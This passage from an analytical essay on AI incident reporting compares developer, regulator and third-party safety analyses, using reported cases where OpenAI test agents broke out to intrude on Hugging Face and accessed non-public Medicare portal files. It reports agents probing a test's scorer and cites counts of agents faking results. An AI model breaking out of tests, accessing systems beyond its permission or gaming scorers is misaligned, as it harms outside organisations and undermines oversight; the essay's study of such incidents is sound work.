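The last row of the table concerns other developers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. A duty to warn rivals might have led both companies to check their own tests sooner, but only if OpenAI had understood in May what its team had seen. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes three state lawmakers' call for an industry-wide pact, which could include that duty.

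### Laying the analyses side by side

The three analyses cannot simply be combined so that each covers what the others left out. Software engineers who build a program from separately checked parts test such combinations with assume-guarantee reasoning. They list what each part assumes about the rest of the program, then confirm that some other part guarantees it. Even under Leveson's worst-case assumption, all three analyses need information that only an outsider has.

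The developer needs attacked organisations to tell it when its agents turn up in their systems. In the third analysis, their security staff detect and contain intruders but may not know whose agents they are dealing with. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which AI model the intruders used. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI's contained credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Nobody in either analysis was responsible for combining this evidence sooner.

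The regulator needs to assume that developers will report dangerous incidents, and a developer can guarantee to report everything the law requires. The assumption and the guarantee match, but the law did not require a report of this break-in, so both sides could do what they undertook to do and the state would still receive no report. The test can show that two undertakings fit each other without showing that they are strong enough.

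The third parties need prompt warnings. OpenAI's technical report says a new protocol will clarify who decides on "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". This is better than having no rule, but the developer still judges when a warning is appropriate. Third parties would also benefit from anything the state learns, but the regulator's analysis includes no way for them to get it.

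The incident's start date also depends on the boundary. For the developer, it began on 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others. A group acting for third parties might choose 26 May, when agents first wrote files to Hugging Face's platform, or 11 July, when the main break-in started. Under California's reporting rules, no incident took place. A deadline with the same wording, counted from the start of "the incident", would therefore fall on different dates for the developer and the third-party group, and would never start running under California's rules.

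Finding mismatches like these requires someone to examine the connections between the bodies. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such an investigator could compare what each body expected of the others, provided the developer did not choose which dates and decisions were in scope.

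### The Medicare portal

A second case did less damage but took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The portal mainly holds figures on health spending, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

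Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Interval | Length | Analysis that would have called for faster feedback |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's access on 19 June until OpenAI's security staff had recorded it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Developer's |
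| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days | Third parties' |
| From the email to the agency's staff seeing it on 11 September | About 36 hours | Third parties' |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of it | Nine days | None of the three |

The developer's analysis addresses the longest delay. If the hazard is that agents act on systems outside the test, the company needs to know within minutes or hours. OpenAI found the access through a review of past activity that it had begun partly because of the July Hugging Face break-in, and might have taken longer without it. Its new monitoring rules cover agents that use tools in training and testing, but only those at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, so an agent running on a weaker model could still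 go unnoticed.

Only the third parties' analysis includes a requirement for the second interval. OpenAI took at least 29 more days to tell the agency once it knew, whereas it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found a connection. The difference may be because Hugging Face was already investigating and could confirm the match at once, while OpenAI's review of past activity covered billions of agent runs and its staff may have wanted to be sure. But a first warning need not be complete. OpenAI published preliminary findings about Hugging Face the day after making the connection, and it could have sent Canberra a similar note in August.

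California's 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the report would have gone to California, and if the much larger attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold, this one surely would have too. An Australian regulator could do its own analysis and require developers to notify a named official. The government may get that chance, since Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027.

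The email shows why the third analysis includes a confirmation. OpenAI wrote at 2.42 a.m. to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and the agency's staff found the message in a daily sweep the following afternoon. An analyst who counted only the sending would call the control action complete. If OpenAI had sought confirmation, it would have learned that nobody had read the email, and a telephone call might have alerted the agency a day and a half sooner.

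Australia also had a part in the delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for its late notice but said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. Hugging Face found its intruders within days using its own tools, but Services Australia did not detect its breach, so for almost three months only OpenAI could have warned it. Organisations with weak detection most need fast notice from developers, and they are also the least able to check whether a developer has told them everything.

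The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. A regulator's analyst could reasonably treat an early announcement as a hazard if the portal was still vulnerable. An analyst for the third parties might worry more about a government that delays an announcement to avoid embarrassment. Immediate private notice, followed by publication on an agreed date, would satisfy both analysts. Researchers who find software flaws commonly disclose them this way.

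### Separate teams, before the outcome is known

All of this benefits from hindsight. An analyst in June might well have listed agents acting outside a test as a hazard, but would have been less likely to single out the decision to resume tests after an outage. An analysis finished in July would also have relied on OpenAI's statement of 21 July that the agents had been after the test's solutions. In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked.

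The comparison also exaggerates the differences between the boundaries, because each analysis covers only one hazard. Full analyses would overlap more, and the developer's analysis might include a hazard about warning outsiders. The two cases involve the same company in the same summer, and OpenAI found one because of the other, so they provide little more evidence than a single case would.

A better test would randomly assign boundaries to separate teams. Twelve teams could receive the same description of a developer's testing arrangements on a particular date, with four using the developer's boundary, four the regulator's and four the third parties'. Several teams would need to use each boundary because analysts differ even when they use the same boundary, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledged about their own study. Each team would submit its list of hazards and missing duties to an independent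 body before anyone knew what would happen.

The organisers could then compare the lists. Suppose that two teams with the same boundary share 60% of their findings on average. If teams with different boundaries share 55%, the boundary makes little difference, but if they share 20%, it makes a large one. Once something goes wrong, the organisers could check which lists had included the failure. They would also need cases where nothing went wrong. They would have to account for the length of each list too, since a team that lists every conceivable hazard will always have included the one that occurred.

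Four more teams could start with the wide analysis that Leveson recommends before working down to each organisation. If their lists covered the joins that the other twelve teams missed, that would be good evidence for her order of work. Otherwise, the extra effort would be hard to justify.

The Dutch workshops on the welfare tool were similar in that city staff and outsiders worked separately on the same map, but nobody there was trying to predict a failure.

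Finding cases would be difficult. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder. Organisers could reconstruct what people knew before each one, but the analysts may have read about the outcome, and any language model they used may have been trained on accounts of it. Using tests still in progress would avoid this problem, but the organisers might wait a long time for a failure, and they would also need a developer to hand over internal documents. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could collect those documents before any incident occurred.
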